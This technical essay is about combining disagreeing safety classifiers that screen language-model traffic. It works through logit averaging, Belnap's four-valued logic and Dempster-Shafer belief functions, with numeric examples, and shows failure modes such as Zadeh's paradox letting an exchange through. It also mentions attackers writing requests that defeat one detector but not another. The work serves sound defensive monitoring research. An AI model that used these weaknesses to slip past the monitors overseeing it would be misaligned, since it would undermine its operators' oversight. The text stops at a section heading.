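# Combining disagreeing safety classifiers: keeping missing evidence apart from conflicting evidence

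## What safety detectors report and what a single score leaves out

Companies that offer large language models to the public usually run one or more separate detectors to check users' requests and the model's replies for safety. Each detector typically outputs a score between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that the exchange is harmful. If there are several scores, the service usually merges them into one and compares the result with a cut-off.

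Merging imperfect sources into one judgement is a much older problem than language models, and statisticians, logicians and engineers have each developed methods for it. Many of these methods take some kind of average, but an average near one half can mean either that no detector had any evidence or that two detectors had strong evidence in opposite directions. Advocates of belief functions and subjective logic, two extensions of probability theory, hold that their methods distinguish these cases. Whether making this distinction is worth the effort depends first on what the detectors output.

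### What the detectors read

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) gives two typical questions of safety moderation, whether the input is harmful and whether the model complied or refused. A misuse classifier addresses the first by estimating whether the request, or the request together with the reply, is harmful. A refusal classifier addresses the second, so it needs the reply. A monitor follows a model while it works, for instance by reading a reply as it appears or the sequence of tools that an AI agent calls. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" more loosely, for any added system that looks for harmful requests once a model is in service.

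One piece of software can do several of these jobs. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard, an openly available guard model, takes a reply and returns a label (safe, unsafe or controversial), a category of harm, and a yes or no on whether the reply is a refusal. *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a second version that issues a new safety label after every token (a word or part of a word), using only the text so far. Other guards read agents' action records or check an exchange against a written policy. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guards of all these kinds, which requires mapping their differing labels onto two, safe and unsafe.

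Two detectors conflict only when they give incompatible answers to the same question, so their outputs must be mapped to a common question before we can say they disagree. Suppose a user asks for help stealing passwords and the model declines. A misuse classifier that reads only the request gives 0.98 for harmful, and a refusal classifier gives 0.98 for refused. Both are right, and nothing harmful has happened. Treating the first output as evidence for "harmful" and the second as evidence for "benign" would create a false conflict, because the two classifiers answer different questions. In what follows, the common question is whether the exchange as a whole is harmful or benign. Those two answers make up the frame, the full list of mutually exclusive possibilities.

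### From a score to an action

Many detectors work internally with the logit, the logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability of harm, the logit is z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and conversely p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 is a probability of 0.50, a logit of +4 is about 0.98, and a logit of −4 is about 0.02. Each one-unit increase in the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A threshold turns the score into an action. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe this for a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, which are the internal numbers the model computes to produce the next word. Because the model computes these anyway, a probe needs very little extra compute. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold τ, the service takes a protective step instead of simply letting the model continue. Their paper also describes a version with two thresholds. The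 exchange passes if its score is at or below the lower threshold, and the system flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. If the score falls in between, a full language model reads the text and decides. Sending an exchange to a further detector or to a human is called escalation. Escalating about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

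Thresholds are easier to set if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of all the exchanges with a score of 0.8, about 80% should turn out harmful. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points to the cost of failure in both directions, since an overconfident guard can let harmful content through and a poorly calibrated one can also block harmless content. The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin b, and weights each gap by the bin's size n_b:

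ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Guard models vary widely on this measure, and some give almost no intermediate scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found one that scored 99.8% of cases at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values would change almost none of its decisions.

Good calibration does not resolve the ambiguity of a middling score. A detector that ignores the exchange and always outputs the overall share of harmful traffic is perfectly calibrated, because exactly that share of the exchanges with that score is harmful. Calibration is a property of a detector's scores over many cases, so it does not show how much evidence lies behind any one score.

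### Two averages and a production system

The simplest way to merge scores is to take the weighted mean of the probabilities, called the linear average. The logit average takes the weighted mean of the logits and converts the result back to a probability. The two averages differ noticeably when one detector is very confident. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5 have a linear average of about 0.75 and a logit average of about 0.97.

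Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a logit average in a system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe. A probe screens every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, itself a fine-tuned language model, and the final logit is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

In a December 2025 trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges.

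Suppose the probe returns a logit of +4 and the classifier a logit of −4, so each is about 98% confident in the opposite answer. The final logit is 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, a probability of about 0.60. If both return 0 instead, the final probability is 0.50. Any threshold below 0.50 or above 0.60 treats the two cases alike. The following table adds two more pairs of logits, combined with the same weights.

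| Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Logit average, as probability | Linear average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | −4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +4 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The logit average is the same in the first two rows, even though two confident detectors contradict each other in one and both are mildly suspicious in the other. The last row shows a different fault. If the classifier's 0 means only that it has no evidence, it should not change the result, but averaging lowers the probe's 0.98 to 0.90 because it treats the lack of evidence as a probability of one half.

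For the 94.5% of exchanges that never reach the second classifier, the probe's score alone decides the outcome. The same final score may therefore come from one detector or two, and it does not show which. A probe logit of −3 looks the same whether the classifier would have confirmed or contradicted it.

One number and a threshold may be all the system needs to decide, quickly and with little compute, whether to refuse. Losing the distinction between conflicting and missing evidence matters if someone wants to handle the two differently.

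Keeping both logits instead of merging them would recover only part of the distinction between missing and conflicting evidence. It would separate +4 and −4 from 0 and 0, but a single detector's logit of 0 is already ambiguous before any merging.

### Three ways to arrive at one half

In the first situation, which we call the silent case, neither of two detectors has any evidence. For example, the exchange might be in a language that neither was trained on.

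In the second case, called the opposed case here, two strong detectors disagree. One assigns nine tenths of its support to "harmful", the other assigns nine tenths to "benign", and each leaves a tenth uncommitted. Belief-function theory represents each detector's output as a mass function, which divides one unit of support among sets of answers.

The third situation needs only one detector, which has excellent evidence that cases of this kind split evenly between harmful and harmless. For example, reviewers may have looked at thousands of very similar requests and found half of them harmful. Something like this must be fairly common in computer security, where, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts closely resemble the ordinary requests of people defending their own systems. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is similar. The guard's instructions reserve it for replies that are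 not explicitly harmful but could become risky in some contexts or for some audiences. The label describes the content, so a detector needs evidence to apply it.

All three situations produce a score of 0.50, but they call for different remedies. If the detectors have no evidence, any competent additional detector would help. If they conflict, it would help to find out which one is wrong. If the requests are an even mix of harmful and harmless, analyzing the same text again is unlikely to help, because the text doesn't contain what distinguishes them.

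On traffic where one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a calibrated detector with no evidence about a particular exchange should output 0.001. A score of 0.001 is therefore ambiguous, since it may come from a lack of evidence or from many past examples of just this kind of request. The worked cases assume even odds at the start, which moves the ambiguous score to 0.50, only to keep the arithmetic short.

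*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested whether a model's own confidence indicates which cases are contested, using online comments, a task related to misuse detection but distinct from it. It asked several models for probabilities on seven attributes of each comment, then compared two signals of disagreement, the model's own confidence and the spread across the attributes. It compared them by AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 435 comments that all the models had scored, the spread did better for two general-purpose models, by 0.045 and 0.082. It did worse for the purpose-built moderation models because their own confidence already tracked disagreement, with an AUROC of up to 0.77. A middling score from a good specialist model may therefore carry some information about disagreement, but it would be unwise to assume the same of a general-purpose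 model used as a judge.

### Balance and weight

John Maynard Keynes drew the underlying distinction in 1921, in a chapter that his collected works reprint as *The Weight of Arguments* (1978). The probability of a conclusion, he wrote, depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence. New evidence can shift that balance either way or leave it unchanged, but it always increases the total amount of evidence, which Keynes called weight. He wrote of this idea, "I remain uncertain as to how much importance to attach to it."

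Peden (2018) warns that lawyers generally use "weight of evidence" for what Keynes called the balance, so the phrase can mean either weight or balance.

The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), connects weight with stability: the more evidence a probability is based on, the less one more item should change it. For example, an analyst who has never seen a certain type of request might treat every possible frequency of harm as equally likely. Her probability that the next request is harmful is then 1/2. If it is harmful, Bayes' rule raises her probability to 2/3. A colleague started from the same position but has since reviewed 100 such requests, 50 of them harmful. His probability is also 1/2, but one more harmful request raises it only to 52/103, or about 0.505. Both analysts would initially report a score of 1/2, although his is based on 100 reviewed requests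 and hers on none.

Weight distinguishes the silent case, which has none, from the opposed and evenly mixed cases, but it doesn't distinguish those two from each other. By Keynes's rule, the second detector in the opposed case adds weight even as it moves the balance back to the middle. Both cases therefore have plenty of evidence and an even balance, and telling them apart requires checking whether the sources agree.

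### Belnap's four states

A logic from the 1970s is built around that question. Nuel Belnap, developing work by J. Michael Dunn, imagined a computer that answers questions using information from several independent sources, some of which may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values* explains that the values in this logic describe what the computer "has been told". The computer may have support for a claim's truth, its falsity, both, or neither. These values are states of the information, not extra kinds of truth, so the exchange is still either harmful or benign whatever the sources have supplied.

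Jakl (2025), in *Four imprints of Belnap's useful four-valued logic in computer science*, writes the four states as pairs of numbers. The first number is 1 if some source supports "harmful" and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for "benign". So (1, 0) is supported true, (0, 1) is supported false, (1, 1) is both and (0, 0) is neither. Merging two sources means taking the larger number in each place. Two opposed sources, (1, 0) and (0, 1), therefore merge to (1, 1), while two silent sources stay at (0, 0). The rule also handles abstention correctly, since merging any state with (0, 0) leaves it unchanged.

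These states can be ranked by truth or by information. The truth ranking runs from (0, 1) at the bottom to (1, 0) at the top, with "both" and "neither" level in the middle. The information ranking runs from "neither" at the bottom to "both" at the top. A single score gives a position only on the truth ranking, so it cannot separate "both" from "neither", the two states we want to tell apart.

Suppose a rule merges two detectors' logits into one probability, treating the detectors alike and "harmful" and "benign" alike. Any such rule gives one half for logits of +4 and −4, and also for two logits of 0. Asking whether the input is benign instead of harmful reverses both signs, so the answer p must become 1 − p. But reversing the signs of +4 and −4 only swaps the two detectors' logits, which doesn't change the answer because the rule treats the detectors alike. So p = 1 − p, and p is one half.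 The same argument works for two logits of 0, which don't change when their signs are reversed. Unequal weights shift the answer for opposed logits slightly, to 0.60 in Anthropic's formula, but the shift reflects which detector has more weight, not the fact that they disagreed.

One limitation of Belnap's states is that they have no degrees. A weak report of harm and a nearly certain one both count as the same 1. Merging never removes a 1, so conflicts accumulate as detectors are added. If ten detectors each wrongly report harm on 5% of benign exchanges, and their errors are independent, about 40% of benign exchanges will have at least one report of harm. The other detectors correctly report "benign", so nearly all of those exchanges end up in "both", which soon stops being informative.

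The states also do not determine what a service should do. Belnap's logic counts two values, "supported true" and "both", as good enough to reason from. In the opposed case, the claim that the exchange is harmful and the claim that it is benign both qualify, so this does not help a service decide whether to release or withhold the reply.

Compound claims can go wrong in a more worrying way. Suppose harm requires both a harmful request and a compliant reply. If the detectors conflict over the request and there is no evidence about the reply, Belnap's table for "and" returns "supported false". That result is a very poor reason to let the exchange through, although it is defensible as a record of the evidence, because one source's denial of the first part is enough to deny the whole and no source supports the whole.

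Later systems keep the two separate tallies and improve on the 0s and 1s. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) asks a language model separately whether it can verify each claim and whether it can refute it. When asked who discovered America, the model could do neither, which a single request for a probability would have hidden. The reasoning program in Tammet's *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) reports four numbers for each claim: positive support, negative support, conflict and ignorance. It does not treat a lack of support for a claim as support for its opposite.

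One of Tammet's examples shows how easily a conflict in the evidence can still be reported as missing evidence. A creature is a bird with confidence 0.5 and not a bird with confidence 0.5, and birds fly with confidence 0.9. The program resolves the conflict over "bird" before it applies the rule about flying, finds no usable support left, and reports complete ignorance about whether the creature flies. The full report names the contested premise, so a reader can trace what happened, but the final number, positive minus negative support, is zero and doesn't show the conflict.

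A good method for combining detectors must give different outputs when evidence is missing and when it conflicts, which no even-handed single score can do. Its output must also lead to a decision to release, refuse or escalate, and Belnap's states alone do not determine that decision. An obvious candidate is to replace the 0s and 1s with three amounts: the support for harmful, the support for benign, and the amount that the evidence has not committed to either.

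## Belief functions and Dempster's rule of combination

The theory of belief functions works with those three amounts. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed its mathematics in the 1960s while looking for ways to draw conclusions from data without assuming prior probabilities, and his *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) already contains a rule for combining sources of information. Glenn Shafer turned this work into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer attributed the book's success partly to how it represents ignorance, as zero belief on both sides of a question.

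### Mass, belief and plausibility

When the frame Θ contains only harmful (H) and benign (B), a mass function m can divide its support among only three non-empty sets, {H}, {B} and the whole frame {H, B}. We can therefore write m as a triple (harmful, benign, undecided). The third number, m(Θ), is the ignorance mass, the support not assigned specifically to either answer.

Shafer's lecture *Probability judgement* (2016) gives an example of where such numbers might come from. His friend Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, tells him that a limb has fallen on his car. If she is reliable, the limb fell, but it may have fallen even if she is unreliable. Her testimony therefore justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and of zero, not 0.1, that no limb fell, because nothing she said supports the latter. By the same reasoning, a detector that reports "harmful" and is reliable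 with probability 0.9 has the mass function (0.9, 0, 0.1).

A more conventional analysis would use prior odds to fill in the missing tenth. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, considers a witness with reliability 0.7 who says a killer is male. Someone who starts from even odds would compute 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Smets keeps the 0.7, arguing that the extra 0.15 comes from an assumption about the population of killers, not from the witness. This seems right for a murder trial, but less obviously right for a service that has measured how much of its traffic is harmful, since that measurement is evidence too.

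Two quantities summarise a mass function. The belief in a set of answers A is the mass that supports A outright, and its plausibility is the mass that does not contradict A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(X), over all X contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(X), over all X that share an answer with A

It follows that Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). For the detector above, "harmful" has belief 0.9 and plausibility 1, while "benign" has belief 0 and plausibility 0.1. With two answers, the gap between belief and plausibility always equals the ignorance mass. The gap is widest for the vacuous mass function, (0, 0, 1), which represents a detector with no evidence. Both answers then have belief 0 and plausibility 1. Reviewers who have found that half of all very similar requests are harmful would instead have (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives each answer a belief and plausibility of 0.5.

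### Several kinds of harm

Many safety detectors also name a category of harm. A frame with four answers (benign, malware, fraud and weapons) has 15 non-empty subsets, and a detector may place mass on any of them. One that recognises computer crime but cannot tell malware from fraud might put 0.6 on {malware, fraud} and leave 0.4 on Θ, the whole frame. A probability distribution would have to split the 0.6 between malware and fraud without any evidence for the split.

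The larger frame also makes ignorance harder to express as a probability. Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1984), compare the vacuous mass function with a distribution that gives each of four possible diagnoses 0.25. On our frame, assigning 0.25 to each answer would make the exchange 75% likely to be harmful, only because three of the four answers are harms. On the two-answer frame, the same lack of evidence would give 50%.

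Smets has a short proof that if we know nothing about which possibility is true, our belief in each must be zero. Suppose there are three exclusive possibilities, and we know only that one of them is true. By symmetry, each has the same belief, a. We also have no more reason to believe "one of these two" than to believe the third, so the pair has belief a too. But belief in the pair must be at least the sum of the beliefs in its members, 2a, and a can be at least 2a only if it is zero.

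The answers on a frame must be mutually exclusive, which Gordon and Shortliffe recognise as a possible obstacle for some systems. A phishing kit is both malware and fraud, so a realistic frame would need additional answers for such overlaps.

### Dempster's rule on the worked cases

Dempster's rule takes every pair of sets, one from each detector, multiplies their masses, and gives the product to whatever answers the two sets have in common. Some pairs have no answer in common. Their products add up to the conflict mass κ, which the rule discards before rescaling the rest to sum to one. In the notation of Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, slightly simplified:

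κ = Σ m₁(X) · m₂(Y), over all pairs with no answer in common

m(A) = [Σ m₁(X) · m₂(Y), over all pairs whose common part is exactly A] / (1 − κ)

In the opposed case, one detector has (0.9, 0, 0.1) and the other (0, 0.9, 0.1). Four products are not zero.

| First detector | Second detector | Product | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmful, 0.9 | benign, 0.9 | 0.81 | conflict |
| harmful, 0.9 | undecided, 0.1 | 0.09 | harmful |
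| undecided, 0.1 | benign, 0.9 | 0.09 | benign |
| undecided, 0.1 | undecided, 0.1 | 0.01 | undecided |

So κ = 0.81, and dividing the other three products by 1 − κ = 0.19 gives (9/19, 9/19, 1/19), or about (0.474, 0.474, 0.053). In the silent case, the only product is 1 × 1, on the whole frame, so the result stays at (0, 0, 1). The next table lists these two pairs with three others.

| Pair | Masses | κ | Combined |
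|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| One silent | (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0.9, 0, 0.1) |
| Agreeing | (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0 | (0.99, 0, 0.01) |
| Opposed | (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.81 | (0.474, 0.474, 0.053) |
| Evenly mixed, twice | (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

With two possible answers, Dempster's original rule keeps missing evidence apart from conflicting evidence. The ignorance mass is 1 when both detectors are silent and about 0.05 when they oppose each other. The rule also handles abstention properly, because a detector with no evidence leaves the other's report unchanged. Anthropic's weighted logit average, with 0.55 of the weight on the confident detector, instead pulled that detector's 0.98 down to 0.90. Two agreeing detectors reinforce each other, because the conclusion fails to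 follow only if both are unreliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

### What the division removes

The opposed result does not show that two strong detectors disagreed, which is a serious defect, because the division removes the 0.81 that measured their conflict. A single detector could report the same triple, (0.474, 0.474, 0.053), by itself.

The result is also very close to (0.5, 0.5, 0), the mass function for requests that really are an even mix of harmful and harmless, and it gets closer as the detectors commit more mass to their opposing conclusions. If each commits 0.99 instead of 0.9, κ rises to 0.98 and the combined masses are (0.497, 0.497, 0.005). Strong conflict is then hard to distinguish from settled evidence of an even split, which calls for a different remedy.

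An easy repair is to store κ with the combined result. Dempster's rule gives the same result whatever order the detectors are combined in, and the overall 1 − κ is the product of the 1 − κ values from each step. But κ can be above zero even when detectors agree. In the last row of the table, two detectors give identical reports and κ is still 0.50, because κ counts each detector's support for "harmful" as conflicting with the other's support for "benign". Storing each detector's masses as well makes it possible to check whether the detectors disagreed.

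On the frame with four answers, κ can also be high even when there is no conflict over whether the exchange is harmful. A medical example from Gordon and Shortliffe can be restated for detectors with the same numbers. One detector assigns a mass of 0.6 to {malware, fraud}. Another has evidence of strength 0.7 against fraud, so it assigns 0.7 to {malware, weapons, benign}. Each detector assigns its remaining mass to Θ. Every set from one detector shares an answer with every set from the other, so κ is 0. The rule gives 0.42 to malware alone, although neither detector assigned any mass to malware alone.

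Suppose a third detector reports fraud with mass 0.8. This conflicts with the 0.42 on malware and the 0.28 on {malware, weapons, benign}, so κ = 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.56. After dividing by 1 − κ = 0.44, fraud has mass 0.545, malware 0.191 and the pair {malware, fraud} 0.082, so the belief that the exchange is harmful is about 0.82. No detector put any mass on "benign" alone. A service that sent every exchange with a high κ to a human would send this one, although the detectors disagree only about which harm it is.

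Merging the categories first would remove that false alarm but make the belief in harm too high. On {harmful, benign}, the three reports become (0.6, 0, 0.4), (0, 0, 1) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), and the rule gives a belief in harm of 0.92 with no conflict. Evidence against fraud undermines the detector that reported fraud, but the smaller frame cannot represent this. Shafer's book states that the rule applies only if the frame is detailed enough to capture how the items of evidence interact.

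### Coded messages and provability

Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) uses a story about codes to explain why the rule multiplies masses and discards some of the products. Someone who knows the true answer writes down a set of answers that contains it. An assistant picks a code at random from a known list, with known probabilities, and uses it to encode and send the set. We see the coded text but not which code the assistant picked, so we decode the text with every code on the list, and each code yields a set of answers. The mass of a set is the total probability of the codes that yield it.

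A detector with masses (0.9, 0, 0.1) is like a message written in one of two possible codes. The message decodes to "harmful" under the first code, which has probability 0.9, and to "harmful or benign" under the second, which has probability 0.1. The second reading is always true, so it gives no information.

When the assistant picks the codes for two such messages independently, the probability of any pair of codes is the product of their separate probabilities. Some pairs decode to sets with no answer in common. Both messages are true, so the assistant cannot have used those pairs, and we condition on this in the ordinary Bayesian way by dropping them and rescaling the rest. Shafer's lecture gives an example with two witnesses. Betty says that a limb fell, and Sally, who is equally reliable, says that none did. They cannot both be reliable, so the remaining possibilities are that only Betty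 is (0.09), only Sally is (0.09), or neither is (0.01). Rescaling turns these into 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19, the same numbers as in the opposed case.

In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), the computer scientist Judea Pearl expressed the same idea in terms of logic, describing Bel(A) as the probability that the available evidence is enough to prove A. After combination by Dempster's rule, it is the probability that the evidence proves A, given that the evidence does not contradict itself. The 0.474 for "harmful" in the opposed case is therefore the probability that the evidence proves the exchange harmful, given that it does not contradict itself, and not the probability that the exchange is harmful. Pearl doubted that people making decisions usually want the probability of a proof.

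Shafer was uncomfortable with the phrase "probability of provability" for a different reason. Witnesses like Betty are right nine times in ten about whatever they report, but listening to them will not prove nine times in ten that a tree fell on his car. Likewise, a mass of 0.9 means that reports of this strength are reliable 90% of the time, not that 90% of exchanges are provably harmful.

On Pearl's reading, dividing by 1 − κ is justified when the sources could not really contradict each other if both were right. Shafer's codes meet this condition. Pearl contrasts them with planning a construction project, where each piece of evidence is an estimate of the chance that some resource will run out. A contradiction there means that no plan can meet all the constraints. Projects do end up in that position, so it would be a mistake to discard that possibility in advance.

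Two safety detectors can pass this test. If both judge whether the whole exchange is harmful under the same policy, they cannot both be right when they disagree. Their contradiction then rules out the 0.81, and dividing by the remaining 0.19 is correct. If they apply different policies, or one judges the request and the other the reply, both may be right and the division is not justified.

Even for detectors that answer the same question, the argument holds only if their reliabilities are independent and there is what Shafer calls an absence of systematic bias. In his story, a sender who knew the list of codes might be able to choose messages that make the rescaling misleading. Safety systems face a similar problem because some users study the detectors and write their requests accordingly. A reliability of 0.9 on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of reliability on requests that an attacker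 has built to defeat one detector and not the other.

A service can partly check its masses and its assumption of independence by measuring how often its detectors contradict each other. If two detectors are independent and each is reliable 90% of the time, at least one is unreliable in only 19% of cases, so strong reports from both should contradict each other at most 19% of the time. If the service sees more contradictions than that, it has overstated its masses or its detectors are dependent, and no combination rule will fix either problem.

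### Discounting

The usual way to correct an overstated mass function is discounting, which moves part of a source's mass to the whole frame. If α is the degree of belief that the source is reliable, then, as *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) writes it,

m^α(A) = α · m(A), for every set A other than Θ

m^α(Θ) = 1 − α · (1 − m(Θ))

With two possible answers, discounting turns (h, b, u) into (αh, αb, 1 − α + αu). *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) explains that we accept the source's report unchanged when α = 1 and are left with the vacuous mass function when α = 0. Betty's (0.9, 0, 0.1) is the flat assertion (1, 0, 0) discounted with α = 0.9. A service that has already allowed for a detector's error rate when setting its masses should not discount them again for the same errors.

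Discounting also handles the one case that Dempster's rule cannot. If one detector reports (1, 0, 0) and the other (0, 1, 0), κ is 1 and the rule would have to divide by zero, so *FNBT* (2025) restricts the rule to κ below 1. Discounting both reports with α = 0.9 turns this pair into the opposed case.

Discounting reduces conflict because it multiplies every product in κ by both detectors' reliabilities. Suppose we trust each detector in the opposed case only half as much as before. Their masses become (0.45, 0, 0.55) and (0, 0.45, 0.55), κ falls from 0.81 to about 0.20, and the combined result is (0.310, 0.310, 0.379). Much of the conflict has become ignorance. If we halve our trust only in the detector that reported "benign", the result is (0.832, 0.076, 0.092), so the discount nearly settles the dispute in the other detector's favor. *Estimation of the qualification and behavior of a contributor*,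 a 2023 paper on crowdsourced answers, correctly presents the reduction in conflict as a way to make belief functions easier to combine, but the decision then depends mostly on the choice of α.

α can also be chosen more finely. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), which works on medical scans, lets a source's reliability depend on which answer is true. A detector could then count as reliable on harmful exchanges and unreliable on benign ones. The network in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* computes a new α for each source after the first, using the source's own evidence, the average across sources and the difference between them. Such a network could learn to distrust whichever source differs from the others. That may well improve accuracy, but it would also reduce κ in the very cases where someone might want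 to see the conflict.

### When no mass is left undecided

Suppose each detector puts all of its mass on single answers, giving "harmful" the masses p and q. The ignorance masses are then zero, and Dempster's rule reduces to multiplying the probabilities and rescaling:

m(H) = p · q / (p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q))

If an engineer treats ordinary classifier scores as complete mass functions, Dempster's rule adds their logits. Logits of +4 and −4 sum to 0, a probability of one half, and so do two logits of 0. The combined score therefore doesn't distinguish strong conflicting evidence from missing evidence.

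Multiplying can also introduce an error that averaging would not. Suppose two calibrated detectors have no evidence, so both output the overall share of harmful traffic, say 0.001. Multiplying and rescaling gives about one in a million, because the rule counts the same base rate twice, as if it were two independent findings.

Denœux states that if either mass function lies entirely on single answers, so does the combination. One fully committed detector therefore removes all the ignorance that the others report. Suppose a detector that has no evidence is combined with one that reports (0.9, 0, 0.1). If the first reports (0, 0, 1), the second's masses are unchanged. If it instead reports its ignorance as a score of one half, (0.5, 0.5, 0), the result is (0.909, 0.091, 0), which puts no mass on ignorance and gives "benign" some support, although neither detector had evidence for it.

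## Zadeh's counterexample and the replies to it

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns two sources that leave no mass undecided. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, set it out in a 1979 memorandum. He reviewed Shafer's book in *AI Magazine* (Vol. 5, No. 3, 1984), then returned to the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), where he recast the theory as a way of querying a database.

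In the example, two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of meningitis, concussion or a brain tumor. The first doctor assigns a mass of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumor. The second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. Each assigns zero to the other's main diagnosis, so their diagnoses match only on a tumor, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The products of the conflicting pairs add up to a conflict mass κ of 0.9999. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − κ gives the tumor a mass of 1, so the rule assigns certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

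Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, call this a "critical failure" of the theory. Dezert and Smarandache show in *DSmT* that replacing the two values of 0.01 with any two numbers between 0 and 1 still makes the tumor certain.

The example applies directly to safety detectors. Suppose a service uses two guards on the frame {cyber, biological, benign}, where the first two are kinds of misuse. One guard assigns 0.99 to cyber and 0.01 to benign, and the other assigns 0.99 to biological and 0.01 to benign. Dempster's rule returns benign with certainty, so the service releases the exchange even though each guard assigned 0.99 to a kind of misuse.

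As an argument against the rule, the example needs four premises:

1. The masses correctly express what the guards' reports mean.
2. Both guards are reliable, and their evidence is independent.
3. The three answers are the right frame.
4. A sound rule would never make certain an answer that both guards consider very unlikely.

### The choice of frame

Changing the frame reverses the verdict. If the service merges the two hazards into "harmful" before combining the guards' reports, each report becomes (0.99, 0.01, 0). The product is 0.9801 for harmful and 0.0001 for benign, so after rescaling, the exchange is harmful with mass 0.9999.

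A third reasonable frame includes "both" as a separate answer, because a request for help hacking into a laboratory that stores pathogens is both cyber misuse and biological misuse. The first guard's 0.99 then goes to {cyber only, both} and the second guard's 0.99 to {biological only, both}.

| Frame | Where the product 0.99 × 0.99 goes | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| cyber, biological, benign | conflict | benign 1 |
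| harmful, benign | harmful | harmful 0.9999 |
| cyber only, biological only, both, benign | both | both 0.9999 |

The guards' reports are the same in every row. The verdict depends on whether the hazards exclude each other, because the rule discards the product of the two strong reports, 0.9801, if they do and keeps it if they don't. Partly for this reason, Dezert and Smarandache build their own theory on frames whose answers may overlap.

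Shafer requires a frame to capture how the items of evidence interact. This condition favors the three-answer frame only if each guard has evidence against the other's hazard. A guard trained on cyber misuse may have no label for biological misuse. Its zero for biological misuse then comes from the missing label, and treating that zero as evidence against biological misuse creates a contradiction that is not in the evidence.

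### What a zero means

If one mass function gives an answer a plausibility of zero, Dempster's rule gives that answer a combined plausibility of zero, whatever the other mass functions are. Tchamova and Dezert explain in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* that this happens because every product that could support the answer has a zero as one of its factors. A hundred more guards reporting biological misuse with mass 0.99 would change nothing, because the cyber guard gives biological misuse a plausibility of zero.

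Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, showed that replacing a zero with a very small value can greatly change the rule's result. Suppose the service gives every answer a mass of at least 0.001 and subtracts the added mass from the largest one. The first guard's masses for cyber, biological and benign become (0.989, 0.001, 0.01), and the second guard's become (0.001, 0.989, 0.01). The products are 0.000989, 0.000989 and 0.0001, which rescale to about 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. The exchange is then about 95% likely to be harmful, with the type of harm unresolved, which is roughly what most people would have said at the start.

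However, the floor has to be high enough. With a floor of 0.0001, benign gets 0.34, and with a floor of 0.000001, it gets 0.98. Many classifiers compute their probabilities with a formula that never gives an exact zero, but this offers little protection if the smallest values are tiny. As we saw, extreme scores are not rare in practice.

Discounting also removes the veto. With a 10% discount on each guard, the first assigns 0.891 to cyber, 0.009 to benign and 0.1 to the whole frame (undecided), and the second does the same with biological in place of cyber. Dempster's rule then gives 0.469 to each hazard, 0.010 to benign and 0.053 to the whole frame. Even a discount of one part in ten thousand lowers benign from 1 to 0.34. The paradoxical result therefore requires guards that are never wrong about what they exclude. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) similarly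 traces the odd result in the doctors example to applying a rule that assumes fully reliable experts to experts who are not.

### Is the model at fault?

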